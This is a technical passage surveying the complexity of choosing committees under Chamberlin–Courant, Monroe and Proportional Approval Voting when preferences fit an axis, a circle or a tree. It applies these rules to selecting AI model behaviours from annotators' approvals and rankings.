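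For the six answers, we can use the sets of approved behaviours as the runs. The algorithm adds b for the annotators who approve {a,b} or {b}, then d for those who approve {c,d} or {d}, and finally f. This again gives {b,d,f}. With only two places, no committee would satisfy everyone, so every pair would have an egalitarian score of zero. The pair {b,d}, which satisfies nine annotators, would tie with {a,b}, which satisfies three.

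Rankings make the egalitarian rule less crude, but ties are still common. Elkind and Ismaili's *OWA-Based Extensions of the Chamberlin–Courant Rule* gives an example, with preferences that are not single-peaked, in which six annotators rank six options for two places. Ordinary CC selects a pair with a total of 27 points that leaves one annotator with their fourth choice. Seven other pairs give every annotator at least their third choice, and the egalitarian rule ties all seven, although their totals range from 20 to 26.

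A natural remedy is to choose the tied pair with the highest total, which here is only one point below the total under ordinary CC. Elkind and Ismaili show how to do this with the same dynamic program. They fix a minimum level of satisfaction, add a very large bonus to every score that reaches it, and set all lower scores to zero. The new scores are still consistent with everyone's rankings, so the program remains correct, and the total shows whether all n annotators received the bonus. Repeating this for each possible minimum finds the highest one that everyone can reach.

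Under the egalitarian rule, one annotator who filled in the form carelessly, or who wants something nearly everyone else objects to, can determine which committee wins. Elkind and Ismaili also study rules that ignore a fixed number of the least satisfied annotators, which seem better suited to feedback from large and partly unreliable samples.

### Monroe's rule and equal numbers of supporters

CC lets one member represent far more annotators than another, which Chamberlin and Courant handled with weighted votes. Monroe wanted each member to have one vote, and in 1995 he proposed a rule that assigns the same number of annotators to each member, or numbers that differ by at most one when the annotators don't divide evenly. A committee's score is the total satisfaction under the best such assignment.

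In the political example, three members must represent ten annotators, so two members represent three people each and one represents four. The committee {b,d,f} now scores only 8, because f must represent three people and only one of them approves it. Monroe's rule selects {b,c,d} or {b,d,e}, which each score 9, so f is left out.

The equal-numbers requirement breaks the dynamic program. An annotator may no longer have their favourite member as their representative, because that member may be full. Adding a behaviour can therefore shift people between several earlier members, and the gain no longer depends on the nearest neighbour alone. Some versions of the rule are still easy to compute on single-peaked profiles, and others are not:

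| Rule | What it maximises | Difficulty on single-peaked profiles |
|---|---|---|
| CC | Total satisfaction, any scores | nm² steps |
| CC | Satisfaction of the worst-off | nm steps for each guarantee tested |
| Monroe | Number of annotators represented by a behaviour they approve | n³m³k³ steps |
| Monroe | Satisfaction of the worst-off | n³m³k³ steps for each guarantee tested |
| Monroe | Total satisfaction, scores that vary by annotator and allow ties | NP-hard |
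| Monroe | Total satisfaction, scores based on rank as in classic CC | Open as of 2022 |

The results in all but the last row are from Betzler and colleagues, who left the last case unresolved in 2013. Elkind and colleagues still listed it as open in 2022. *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates* (2013) proves that this case is NP-hard under a related condition, in which the annotators can be put in order instead of the behaviours.

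Even the polynomial cases of Monroe's rule may be slow. With 1,000 annotators, 50 behaviours and five places, nm² is 2.5 million, while n³m³k³ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Trying all 2.1 million committees would probably be quicker, since the best assignment for any one committee is easy to find.

The NP-hardness proof uses Exact 3-Cover, the problem of deciding whether some sets from a given collection of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once. Betzler and colleagues create one behaviour for each set, and one behaviour and four annotators for each element. Every committee member must represent exactly three annotators. One of each element's four annotators can accept only that element's behaviour, which forces that behaviour into the committee. The behaviour then has room for two of the other three annotators, leaving one per element. The committee meets its target only if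 the remaining members, which all stand for sets, represent these leftover annotators perfectly. They can do so exactly when their sets solve the Exact 3-Cover problem.

This profile is single-peaked only in a weak sense. Most of its annotators are indifferent among all the set behaviours except one, so those behaviours could be placed in any order on their part of the axis. Rank-based scores don't allow such ties, so the proof does not settle the case in the last row of the table.

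Betzler and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which one candidate can fill several places. Suppose there are three places, and four people rank the candidates a, b, c while two rank them c, b, a. Monroe's rule selects all three candidates and assigns two of the four people who prefer a to b, their second choice. The compromise gives two places to a and one to c, so everyone is represented by their favourite.

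## Finding the best Proportional Approval Voting committee by linear programming

The dynamic program for Chamberlin–Courant works because the points that a new member adds depend only on the member directly to its left. Under PAV, they also depend on how many approved members each annotator already has. Suppose we add e, the clear opinion, to either {b,d} or {c,d}, so that its left-hand neighbour is d in both cases. The four annotators who approve {c,d,e} have one approved member in {b,d}, so e adds 4 × 1/2 = 2 points. They have two in {c,d}, so there e adds only 4 × 1/3, or about 1.33. A partial committee can therefore overtake a higher-scoring one when later members join, and an algorithm that keeps only the best committee for each rightmost member may discard the start of the optimal committee.

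Fitzsimmons, Hassan and Hemaspaandra (2025), in *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules*, show that many processors could share the work of finding a CC committee, because the CC method stores little about earlier choices. PAV requires storing more, and Elkind and Lackner designed dynamic programs that do this. One stores which of the last s behaviours on the axis are in the committee, where s is the size of the largest ballot. Its running time grows with 2^s, which is manageable if nobody approves more than ten behaviours, but if someone approves 40, the factor is about a trillion. Another stores the number of approved members so far for each annotator whose run of approved behaviours has started but not ended. If a behaviour can have 100 supporters and the committee has five places, there may be 6^100 combinations to store.

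Elkind and Lackner found polynomial-time algorithms for some special cases, such as Thiele rules whose weights drop to zero after a fixed number of members. They conjectured that finding the best PAV committee remains NP-hard on both candidate-interval and voter-interval ballots. *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (Peters, 2016) refuted this for candidate-interval ballots, assuming P ≠ NP, with a polynomial-time method that does not move along the axis. *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (Manurangsi and Sornat, 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for voter-interval ballots.

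### PAV as an integer program

An integer program asks for whole numbers that maximise a weighted sum while satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities. Solving integer programs is NP-hard in general, so writing PAV as one does not by itself make it easy. Peters's program has two sets of variables, each of which must be 0 or 1:

- y(c) is 1 if behaviour c is in the committee.
- x(i, ℓ) is 1 if annotator i approves at least ℓ members of the committee, for each ℓ from 1 to k.

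The program is:

maximise Σᵢ [ x(i, 1) + x(i, 2)/2 + … + x(i, k)/k ]

subject to

Σ y(c) over all behaviours c = k

x(i, 1) + x(i, 2) + … + x(i, k) ≤ Σ y(c) over the behaviours c in Aᵢ, for each annotator i.

The equation fixes the committee size, so the y variables always describe a committee W of k behaviours. The right-hand side of annotator i's inequality is then t = |Aᵢ ∩ W|, the number of members that i approves, so at most t of i's x variables can be 1. Because the coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on decrease, the total is highest when the first t variables are 1 and the rest are 0. Annotator i then contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, as under PAV. The program's highest value for each committee is therefore that committee's PAV score, and the best solution overall is a PAV winner.

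The argument works for every Thiele rule if we replace the fractions with the rule's weights. Avramidis and colleagues remark that the weights can also differ between annotators. Each annotator's weights must not increase from one approved member to the next, because otherwise the program could count an annotator's second approved member without counting a first.

### Dropping the whole-number requirement

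The linear relaxation allows each variable to take any value from 0 to 1, so a committee may contain half of one behaviour and half of another. We can solve it in polynomial time. Every real committee is still a possible solution, so the relaxation's maximum is at least as high as the best PAV score, and it may be higher if a fractional committee scores better than every real one. But if the optimal solution consists of whole numbers, it is a real committee with the highest possible PAV score.

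We therefore need to know when the solution consists of whole numbers. The permitted values of the variables form a solid with flat faces, with one dimension per variable, and a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at one of the corners. At a corner, enough constraints hold with equality to determine every variable, so the corner is the only solution of a square system of linear equations. Fang (2024), in *Totally Unimodular Matrices*, uses Cramer's rule to write each variable as a fraction whose denominator is the determinant of the system's matrix, a number obtained from the entries by multiplying, adding and subtracting. The coefficients and right-hand sides in Peters's program are whole numbers, so the numerators are too. If the denominator is 1 or −1, every variable is a whole number.

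The determinant can't be 0, because the equations have only one solution. So it is enough that every square submatrix of the constraint matrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1, a property called total unimodularity.

### Why an axis makes the matrix totally unimodular

Peters gives a small example with four behaviours and two places, in which one annotator approves {a,b,c} and the other approves {c,d}. If we move all the variables to one side, the constraints have these coefficients:

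| Constraint | x(1,1) | x(1,2) | x(2,1) | x(2,2) | y(a) | y(b) | y(c) | y(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The y columns contain the table of ballots from the search for an axis, plus a row of 1s for the committee size. When the columns follow the axis, the 1s in every row are consecutive. Deleting rows or columns can't open a gap between them, so every square submatrix of this part also has consecutive 1s in each row.

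Matrices of this kind are totally unimodular. Peters takes this from a textbook, but the proof is short. If we take any square matrix with consecutive 1s in its rows and, starting from the right, subtract from each column the column to its left, the determinant doesn't change. The row 0 1 1 0, for instance, becomes 0 1 0 −1. In general, a 1 remains where the run began, and a −1 appears just after it ended unless the run reached the last column. Each row now has at most one 1, at most one −1, and 0s elsewhere.

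If some row is all zeros, the determinant is 0. If every row has both a 1 and a −1, then every row adds up to 0, and the determinant is again 0. Otherwise some row has a single nonzero entry, and expanding along that row gives plus or minus the determinant of a smaller matrix, whose rows again have at most one 1 and one −1. Repeating the argument on the smaller matrices shows that the original determinant is −1, 0 or 1.

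We now add the x columns. Each x variable appears only in its own annotator's constraint, so its column has a single nonzero entry, −1. If a square submatrix includes such a column, we can expand its determinant along that column. The result is either 0 or plus or minus the determinant of a smaller submatrix, and we can repeat this until only y columns are left. The constraints that keep each variable between 0 and 1 involve one variable each, so we can expand along their rows in the same way.

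The whole constraint matrix is therefore totally unimodular whenever the ballots satisfy candidate interval. Every corner is then a whole-number solution, so an exact polynomial-time algorithm for PAV can solve the relaxation and return an optimal corner. For 1,000 annotators, 50 behaviours and five places, the program has 5,050 variables and 1,001 constraints, not counting the limits on single variables.

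The algorithm needs to return a corner because, when committees tie, an optimal point can include fractions of candidates. In Peters's example, {c,d} and {a,c} both have the highest PAV score, 2.5. Taking all of c and half each of a and d also scores 2.5, because this point lies midway between the two committees. Some linear programming methods stop at such points when there is a tie and need a further step to reach a corner.

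### Checking the six answers

For the ten annotators and six answers to the political question, the program has 30 x variables, six y variables and 11 constraints. The best solution sets y(b), y(c) and y(d) to 1 and the other y variables to 0, for a value of 11.5.

We can confirm by hand that fractional values can't improve on this. Let s be the sum of y(c) over the behaviours that an annotator approves. The annotator contributes at most s, because no coefficient exceeds 1. The contribution is also at most 1/2 + s/2, because only the first x variable has a coefficient above 1/2, and that variable can't exceed 1. We use the first limit for the five annotators who approve {a,b}, {b}, {d} or {f}, and the second for the five who approve {c,d,e} or {c,d}.

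The five constant halves in the second limit add up to 2.5 points. Everything else is a fixed number of points for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if fully included | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |

For example, d is worth 1 point for the annotator who approves only d and half a point for each of the five annotators in the other group. The committee has three places and each behaviour can fill at most one, so the behaviours add at most 3.5 + 3 + 2.5 = 9 points. No solution, fractional or not, can therefore exceed 2.5 + 9 = 11.5. Only {b,c,d} reaches this limit, because any other way of filling the places would use behaviours worth fewer points.

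Linear programming always allows a proof of this kind, and most solvers compute the limits along with the solution. If a developer published both, outsiders could confirm that the committee was the best without solving the program again.

### Rankings and ordered weighted averages

The most obvious integer program for CC with rankings has a variable for each pair of an annotator and a behaviour, which is 1 if the behaviour represents the annotator. The annotators' preferences appear only as scores in the sum to be maximised. The constraints require each annotator to have one representative and every representative to be in the committee. These constraints are the same for every profile of a given size, so their matrix is the same whether or not the preferences are single-peaked, and it is not totally unimodular.

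Peters moves the preferences into the constraints by splitting each annotator's score into separate points, one for each rank. Let x(i, r) be 1 if the committee contains a member at rank r or better in annotator i's ranking. With the classic scores, the program is:

maximise Σᵢ [ x(i, 1) + x(i, 2) + … + x(i, m − 1) ]

subject to

Σ y(c) over all behaviours c = k

x(i, r) ≤ Σ y(c) over the behaviours c that i places at rank r or better, for each i and r.

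If an annotator's highest-ranked committee member is at rank r, the committee earns one point for each rank from r to m − 1, for a total of m − r. For example, an annotator who ranks the six answers f, e, d, c, b, a has d in third place, so the committee {b,c,d} earns the points for ranks 3, 4 and 5, which gives 3 points, as before. For other scores, we multiply the point for rank r by the difference between the scores for ranks r and r + 1.

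The behaviours at rank r or better are the annotator's top set of size r, so they form an unbroken run of the axis when the profile is single-peaked. The y columns again have consecutive 1s in every row, and each x column has a single −1, so the proof for PAV applies without change.

This adds little for CC, because the dynamic program is already fast, but the same technique works for rules that count several members for each annotator and use the annotator's full ranking. Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang introduced a large class of such rules based on ordered weighted averages. Each rule sorts an annotator's scores for the k members from highest to lowest, multiplies them by fixed weights α₁, α₂, …, αₖ, and adds the results to get the annotator's contribution. (The rules that Elkind and Ismaili study instead use such weights to combine the satisfaction of different annotators.) The table shows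 some examples, with the contribution to the committee {b,c,d} from the annotator above, who gives d, c and b the scores 3, 2 and 1.

| Weights | Which members count | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | The favourite only, as in CC | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | The two favourites equally | 5 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 | All, with PAV's weights | 4.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | All equally | 6 |

The last rule selects the k behaviours with the highest Borda scores. PAV belongs to the class too, using the weights in the third row and scores of 1 for approved behaviours and 0 for the rest.

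Peters's program for this class combines the previous two. The variable x(i, ℓ, r) is 1 if annotator i places at least ℓ members of the committee at rank r or better. For each annotator and rank, the sum of these variables over ℓ can't exceed the number of members the annotator places at that rank or better. In the objective, the coefficient of x(i, ℓ, r) is αℓ times the difference between the scores for ranks r and r + 1. The sets in the constraints are again top sets, so the constraint matrix is totally unimodular on single-peaked profiles. The program is much larger than the one for PAV, with about 245,000 variables for 1,000 annotators, 50 behaviours and five places.

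As with Thiele rules, the weights must not increase. This excludes the rule with weights 0, 0, …, 1, under which an annotator's satisfaction depends only on the member they like least. Such a rule might suit a constitution, where people have to live with every principle the developer adopts. It is still easy to compute another way, because on a single-peaked profile an annotator's least-liked member is always the leftmost or the rightmost. We can therefore compare the possible pairs of end members and fill the remaining places with any candidates between them.

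Peters also shows how to maximise the number of approved committee members that the worst-off annotator gets. For instance, to test whether some committee gives everyone at least two approved members, we can require the sum of y(c) over each annotator's approved behaviours to be at least 2. This leaves the runs of 1s intact, and we can find the highest number that everyone can reach by repeating the test a few times with different minimums. It is unclear whether the same can be done for ordered weighted averages in general.

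### Solving the program without knowing the axis

The dynamic program needs the axis as an input, but Peters's linear program needs only the ballots. Reordering the columns of a matrix can change the sign of a determinant but not its absolute value. So if some order of the behaviours gives consecutive 1s, the matrix is totally unimodular however the developer lists them.

Standard solvers first solve the linear relaxation and stop if the solution is in whole numbers. Otherwise, they pick a behaviour with a fractional value, solve the problem once with that behaviour in the committee and once without it, and repeat as needed. The program describes PAV correctly for every profile, so the result is a winning committee whether or not an axis exists. The lack of an axis can only increase the running time. The dynamic program, by contrast, can return a losing committee without warning, as it did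 for the five ballots that fit no axis.

Peters argues that this makes the usual workflow unnecessary. A developer can go straight to a general solver, without first testing the ballots for several kinds of structure and running a special algorithm if one is present. This also saves programming those steps. Only the y variables need splitting, because once they are whole numbers, some optimal solution has whole-number x variables too. There are therefore at most m yes-or-no decisions, however many annotators there are.

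A whole-number solution does not show that the profile is single-peaked, so a developer who wants to know whether an axis exists has to search for one separately. Peters notes that the matrix for CC is totally unimodular whenever a profile contains only two different rankings, but two rankings may share no axis, as with w, x, y, z and z, x, y, w.

Peters (2017) points out in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity for Multiwinner Elections* that one can change the sum to be maximised without losing the guarantee, because total unimodularity depends only on the constraints. In the political example, a developer who is uneasy about f (arguing for one side only) but doesn't want to ban it might subtract a penalty times y(f) from the total. Under CC, leaving f out satisfies only one fewer annotator, so any penalty above 1 point would keep it out.

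### What happens when there is no axis

Suppose we must select two of four behaviours, and six annotators each approve a different pair: {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c}, {b,d} and {c,d}. Any committee of two satisfies every annotator except the one who approves the other two behaviours, so the best CC score is 5. The relaxation lets us select half of each behaviour, which adds up to the two allowed. Each annotator's approved behaviours then add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so all six annotators count as satisfied.

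Under PAV, every committee scores 5.5, because one annotator approves both members and four approve one. The relaxation again reaches 6 by selecting half of each candidate. Under both rules, this is the only solution that reaches 6, so the solver can't find an equally good solution without fractions.

The values of 1/2 come from ballots such as {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}. No ordering of the behaviours puts each ballot's two behaviours next to each other, and the ballot matrix has determinant 2. If the y-values of each annotator's approved behaviours must add up to 1, the only solution is y(a) = y(b) = y(c) = 1/2.

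Treating the fractions as probabilities does not achieve the relaxation's score of six. Tossing a coin between {a,b} and {c,d} would include each behaviour half the time, but either committee would satisfy only five people.

In this example, a solver needs to split only once. Whether it forces a into the committee or leaves it out, the relaxation gives a CC score of 5, and the search ends because a real committee achieves this score. The gap can be much larger with more behaviours. Suppose there are 20 behaviours, ten places and one annotator approving each of the 190 pairs. Every committee then leaves 45 annotators with neither behaviour they approve, so the best CC score is 145, while the relaxation gives 190. A solver has to keep splitting until its upper limit equals the score of a real committee, and in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of behaviours.

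## How far preferences can depart from one axis before the problem is hard again

Some profiles that fit no axis have another structure that keeps committee selection easy. We can try ordering the annotators instead of the behaviours, arranging the behaviours in a circle, or setting aside the few ballots or behaviours that don't fit an axis.

### Ordering the annotators

A profile of approval ballots satisfies voter interval if we can order the annotators, for example from most cautious to most permissive, so that the supporters of each behaviour are next to each other. Lassota and Sornat suggest ordering voters by age, income or education when candidates appeal to particular groups. The ten annotators in the political example satisfy the condition in the order the table lists them: the first two approve a, the first three approve b, the fourth to the eighth approve c, and so on.

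The counterpart for rankings is called single-crossing. The preference between any two behaviours switches at most once along the line of annotators. If the most cautious annotators prefer c (a balanced account) to e (a clear opinion), annotators further along may prefer e, but once one does, everyone after them must too. A single-crossing profile may have no axis. For example, the rankings w, x, y, z and z, x, y, w share no axis, although any two rankings are single-crossing.

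CC is easy to compute on single-crossing profiles because the annotators whom each committee member represents form an unbroken stretch of the line. If a represented people on both sides of someone represented by b, the preference between a and b would switch twice along the line. A dynamic program can therefore solve the problem by dividing the line into k stretches and giving each its best single behaviour. According to Elkind and colleagues, one such program takes on the order of nmk steps, or about 250,000 for 1,000 annotators, 50 behaviours and five places. Betzler and colleagues had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for CC on voter-interval ballots.

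PAV proved much more difficult. On a voter-interval profile, the ballot matrix has consecutive 1s in its columns instead of its rows. The ballot matrix is still totally unimodular, because swapping rows and columns doesn't change a determinant. The trouble comes from the committee-size constraint, which adds a row of 1s. Take three annotators who approve {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d}:

| Constraint | y(a) | y(b) | y(c) | y(d) |
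|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ballots satisfy voter interval but not candidate interval, since a can't be next to three other behaviours on an axis. Subtracting the three annotators' rows from the top row turns it into −2, 0, 0, 0, so the determinant is −2, which allows fractional corners. If the committee has two places and each annotator's approved behaviours must add up to 1, the only solution is half of each behaviour. Lassota and Sornat extend the pattern to larger profiles, whose determinants can be as far from zero as we like.

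A problem isn't necessarily NP-hard just because its matrix isn't totally unimodular, so the complexity of PAV on voter-interval profiles remained open for about ten years after Elkind and Lackner raised the question in 2015. Lassota and Sornat found a polynomial-time algorithm for profiles in which each behaviour has at most two supporters, without requiring any order of the annotators. PAV is NP-hard in general when each behaviour has three supporters. Two independent proofs settled the voter-interval case in April and May 2026. Both give polynomial-time algorithms for every Thiele rule and allow different weights for different annotators.

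### Charging a price for each committee member

Manurangsi and Sornat remove the committee-size constraint and charge a price λ for each member instead. The problem becomes:

maximise score(W) − λ|W|, over committees W of any size.

The matrix is now totally unimodular, so linear programming finds the best committee for any given penalty per member. Higher penalties lead to smaller committees, so we can use binary search to find a penalty at which the best committee has exactly k members. That committee also has the highest score of any committee of size k, because all committees of that size incur the same total penalty.

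The method fails if no penalty per member produces a committee of size k. Suppose six annotators approve {p}, {p,s}, {q}, {q,s}, {r} and {r,s}. The best CC score is 3 with one member, 4 with two and 6 with three. After subtracting the penalty, a committee of two does at least as well as a committee of one only if the penalty is at most 1, and at least as well as a committee of three only if it is at least 2. So no penalty produces a committee of two.

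These six ballots don't satisfy voter interval. Manurangsi and Sornat prove that on voter-interval profiles the best score is a concave function of committee size, meaning that each additional place adds no more than the one before. They show that, given a committee of k − 1 members and another of k + 1, we can always choose k of their members whose score is at least the average of the two. The proof treats each behaviour as the stretch of annotators who approve it. If the two committees have no members in common, it goes as follows:

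1. Pool the 2k stretches. Sort their starting points and end points separately, then pair the earliest start with the earliest end, the second with the second, and so on. Each annotator still lies in the same number of stretches.
2. Deal the new stretches alternately into two sets of k. The starts and ends are both in order, so the stretches that contain a given annotator are consecutive in the list. The two sets therefore cover each annotator equally often or differ by one.
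3. Each further approved member is worth no more than the one before, so an even split gives each annotator the highest combined score. Together, the two sets score at least as much as the original committees, and at least one set reaches the average.
4. The new stretches may not match any real behaviours, so undo the pairing one swap at a time. Each swap turns two overlapping stretches into their union and their intersection. If our set contains both stretches, it keeps both results. If it contains only one, it takes the union, so no annotator loses an approved member.

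For example, suppose one committee has a single behaviour, approved by annotators 1–5, and the other has three behaviours, with supporters 1–2, 3 alone, and 4–5. Sorting gives the stretches 1–2, 1–3, 3–5 and 4–5, and dealing them out gives the sets {1–2, 3–5} and {1–3, 4–5}. Undoing the pairing turns 1–3 and 3–5 back into 1–5 and 3 alone, so the first set becomes {1–2, 1–5}, which contains only real behaviours. This set has a PAV score of 6, while each of the original committees scores 5.

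If several committee sizes tie at the critical price, the solver may return the wrong size. The algorithm then repeatedly combines a winning committee that is too small with one that is too large until it reaches k members.

The main ideas came from Google's Gemini models. Gemini Pro first proposed an incorrect algorithm that could select more than k behaviours. When Manurangsi and Sornat pointed this out, it suggested adding a penalty, but it couldn't prove concavity. They then gave Gemini Deep Think a self-contained statement of the concavity claim, which it proved in a single response. The published proof is essentially the same, but the statement it proves is slightly more general.

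### Moving weight to behaviours with more support

Avramidis and colleagues keep the committee-size constraint and use the same linear relaxation as Peters. They prove that on voter-interval profiles the relaxation always has a whole-number optimum, even though its constraint matrix is not totally unimodular.

Their proof uses dominance between behaviours. Behaviour x dominates behaviour y if everyone who approves y also approves x, and at least one other person approves x. Lassota and Sornat had shown that, under any Thiele rule, at least one optimal committee includes every behaviour that dominates any behaviour in it. Under PAV, all optimal committees do. In the political example, b dominates a, d dominates c and e, and c dominates e. This leaves six of the 20 possible committees to check, including the winners under AV, PAV and CC.

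The algorithm of Avramidis and colleagues first solves the relaxation, which may give a fractional solution. If a behaviour has a positive share and another that dominates it has a share below 1, the algorithm moves weight from the first to the second. This leaves no annotator worse off. When no such pair is left, the algorithm elects the behaviours with a share of 1 and discards those with a share of 0. It then fills the remaining places from the behaviours with fractional shares, none of which dominates another.

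This last step is easy because the remaining ballots satisfy candidate interval. On a voter-interval profile, the annotators who approve a behaviour form an unbroken stretch. Without dominance, no stretch is a proper part of another, so ordering the behaviours by where their stretches start also orders them by where they end. Each annotator then approves an unbroken run of this list, and Peters's method finds a whole-number solution. The program adjusts the weights to account for the approved members each annotator already has. The result scores at least as much as the fractional solution, because the fractional shares were one way of filling the remaining places.

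In the example with {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d}, suppose we start with half of each behaviour. Since a dominates the others, we can move b's half to a. Behaviour a is then fully included, and c and d remain at one half each. The algorithm gives the remaining place to c or d, and both {a,c} and {a,d} are optimal under PAV, with 3.5 points each.

Moving weight in this way always raises the PAV score, so no such move is possible in an optimal PAV solution. Avramidis and colleagues prove that every optimal corner for PAV is therefore a whole-number solution. A developer can use the same procedure as for profiles with an axis, without knowing whether the order is over the behaviours or the annotators.

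CC may need the extra steps because an annotator's approved members after the first add nothing to the score. Suppose we allow three places and add a fifth behaviour that all three annotators approve. The new behaviour satisfies everyone, so a solver may fill the other two places with half of each of a, b, c and d.

The second proof applies to any domain in which removing dominated behaviours leaves candidate-interval ballots. In one such domain, each annotator and each behaviour is an interval on a line, and annotators approve the behaviours whose intervals overlap theirs. This might suit default settings that each produce a range of answers, if annotators approve any setting that sometimes gives an answer they like. Shrinking the behaviours to points gives the candidate-interval domain, and shrinking the annotators to points gives the voter-interval domain.

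More demanding annotators might approve a setting only if its whole range lies within theirs. Avramidis and colleagues prove that the resulting profiles are exactly the "linearly consistent" ones, a class other researchers had defined differently, and that this class is strictly larger than the one based on overlap. Every Thiele rule can be computed in polynomial time on both classes.

### Trees

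The political example extends naturally to a tree. We could put the balanced account in the centre, with three branches leading to declining to answer, advocacy for one side, and advocacy for the other.

Avramidis and colleagues show that their results don't hold if annotators and behaviours are connected parts of a tree instead of intervals on a line. One example is a star, a tree with one centre and many outer points, where each outer point has a behaviour and the centre has none. An annotator can occupy the centre and any set of outer points, and approves exactly the behaviours at those points. Every approval profile can therefore be represented this way, so both CC and PAV remain NP-hard.

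A stricter condition puts a behaviour at every point of the tree and requires each ballot to be a connected part of it. On a star, anyone who approves two outer behaviours must then also approve the central one. Avramidis and colleagues prove that CC is still NP-hard. Their proof adds many annotators who each approve a single outer behaviour, so that including the central behaviour wastes a place on the committee.

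PAV is NP-hard on these profiles too. If everyone approves the centre, some optimal committee includes it. The remaining members must then be optimal under a Thiele rule with weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for ballots that can contain any set of outer behaviours. Finding such members is NP-hard, as it is for every Thiele rule except AV.

For rankings, a profile is single-peaked on a tree if all the top sets are connected. Elkind and colleagues report that the classic form of CC is NP-hard on such profiles, although the egalitarian version can be solved in polynomial time. The classic form becomes easy if the tree has few end points, and our three-branch tree has only three. Elkind and colleagues list no similar result for PAV.

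Classic CC is also easy on stars, however many end points they have. Each annotator's top two behaviours must be connected, so everyone ranks the centre first or second. A committee that includes the centre therefore gives everyone their first or second choice, and the other places can go to the behaviours with the most first-place rankings. If instead the annotators form a tree and the rankings are single-crossing along each of its paths, CC takes polynomial time whatever the tree's shape.

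### Circles

The annotator in an earlier example approves a (declining to discuss the matter) and f (arguing for one side) but nothing in between. This ballot fits if we bend the axis from a to f into a circle and require each ballot to be an unbroken arc. Some profiles, such as the six ballots {a,b}, {b,c}, {c,d}, {d,e}, {e,f} and {f,a}, fit this circle but no straight axis.

PAV and CC take polynomial time on a circle. If we cut the circle at any point, a ballot that crosses the cut splits into two pieces, but the behaviours it leaves out form an unbroken run. The number of committee members an annotator approves is k minus the number they don't approve, so we can write the annotator's constraint in terms of the behaviours left out. Every row then has an unbroken run of nonzero entries, all with the same sign, and the proof of total unimodularity for a single axis applies. The rewritten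 program allows exactly the same solutions as the original, so the original also has whole-number corners. The same argument works for CC with rankings if every top set is an arc.

Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2020), in *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph*, note that rankings that are single-peaked on a circle can produce any pattern of majority preferences, including cycles. When rankings are single-peaked on a tree, an odd number of annotators always have a majority winner, yet CC is NP-hard. An odd number of annotators also always have a majority winner when rankings are group-separable, meaning that any set of behaviours can be split into two parts such that each annotator ranks all of one part above all of the other. For these rankings, CC is NP-hard if a representative scores 1 point when it is among an annotator's top two and 0 otherwise. So the absence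 of majority cycles is neither necessary nor sufficient for committee selection to be easy.

Escoffier and colleagues also study rankings on any connected network of behaviours. Every profile fits the network that links all pairs, so they look for a network with as few links as possible. Finding one is NP-hard in general, but checking whether a profile fits a chain, a tree or a network with at most one loop takes polynomial time. Fewer links don't necessarily make committee selection easier. A tree on m behaviours has m − 1 links, one fewer than a circle, but is harder for both rules.

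### Two axes and several dimensions

Some annotators might rank answers mainly by how cautious they are, and others by how detailed they are, so that each group has its own axis. Elkind and colleagues report a polynomial-time test for whether a profile of rankings splits into two such groups. With three or more groups, the problem is NP-hard.

PAV and CC remain NP-hard even when the annotators split into two groups and we know an axis for each. The earlier NP-hardness proofs for both rules rely on networks with three links at every point, where each link represents an annotator who approves only its two ends. By a known theorem, we can colour the links of any such network with two colours so that the links of each colour form separate chains. Laying the chains of one colour end to end gives an axis for the annotators of that colour, so the earlier proofs still apply when both axes are known.

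People may also weigh two qualities at once, which we can model by placing annotators and behaviours in a plane and letting each annotator approve every behaviour within some distance. Both rules are again NP-hard, because the underlying network problems remain NP-hard for networks that we can draw without crossings. Adding an even number of extra points along each link makes all the links short, so an annotator placed halfway along a link can approve its two ends and nothing else. (For PAV, we also need some annotators who approve only one behaviour each, so that every behaviour has three supporters.) For rankings by distance in two or more dimensions, Elkind and colleagues listed the complexity of committee rules as an open problem in 2022.

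A looser definition of single-peakedness in several dimensions hardly restricts preferences over short lists of behaviours. Elkind and colleagues prove that, under one such definition, every profile with at most 2^(2^(d−1)) behaviours is single-peaked in d dimensions. Any rankings of up to 16 behaviours therefore fit in three dimensions, and any rankings of up to 256 fit in four.

### Profiles that nearly fit an axis

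Sometimes a profile fits an axis except for a few annotators, who may have misunderstood the task or hold an unusual view. For complete rankings, finding the smallest set of annotators to remove so that the rest fit an axis is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set at most twice as large as necessary.

Once we know which annotators don't fit the axis, we can compute an exact CC committee for everyone. One way is to try every set of representatives for the exceptional annotators, force those behaviours into the committee, and use the dynamic program to fill the other places. With 50 behaviours, three exceptional annotators would require about 21,000 runs, and ten could require about 13 billion. Elkind and colleagues report that the running time is polynomial for any fixed number of exceptions, but the exponent grows with that number. They list no equivalent result for PAV.

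Ignoring the exceptional annotators is much faster, and the loss is limited. If 20 of 1,000 annotators don't fit the axis, the best CC committee for the other 980 satisfies at most 20 fewer people than the best committee for all 1,000. But a committee is supposed to represent people with unusual views, and the 20 ignored annotators may share such a view.

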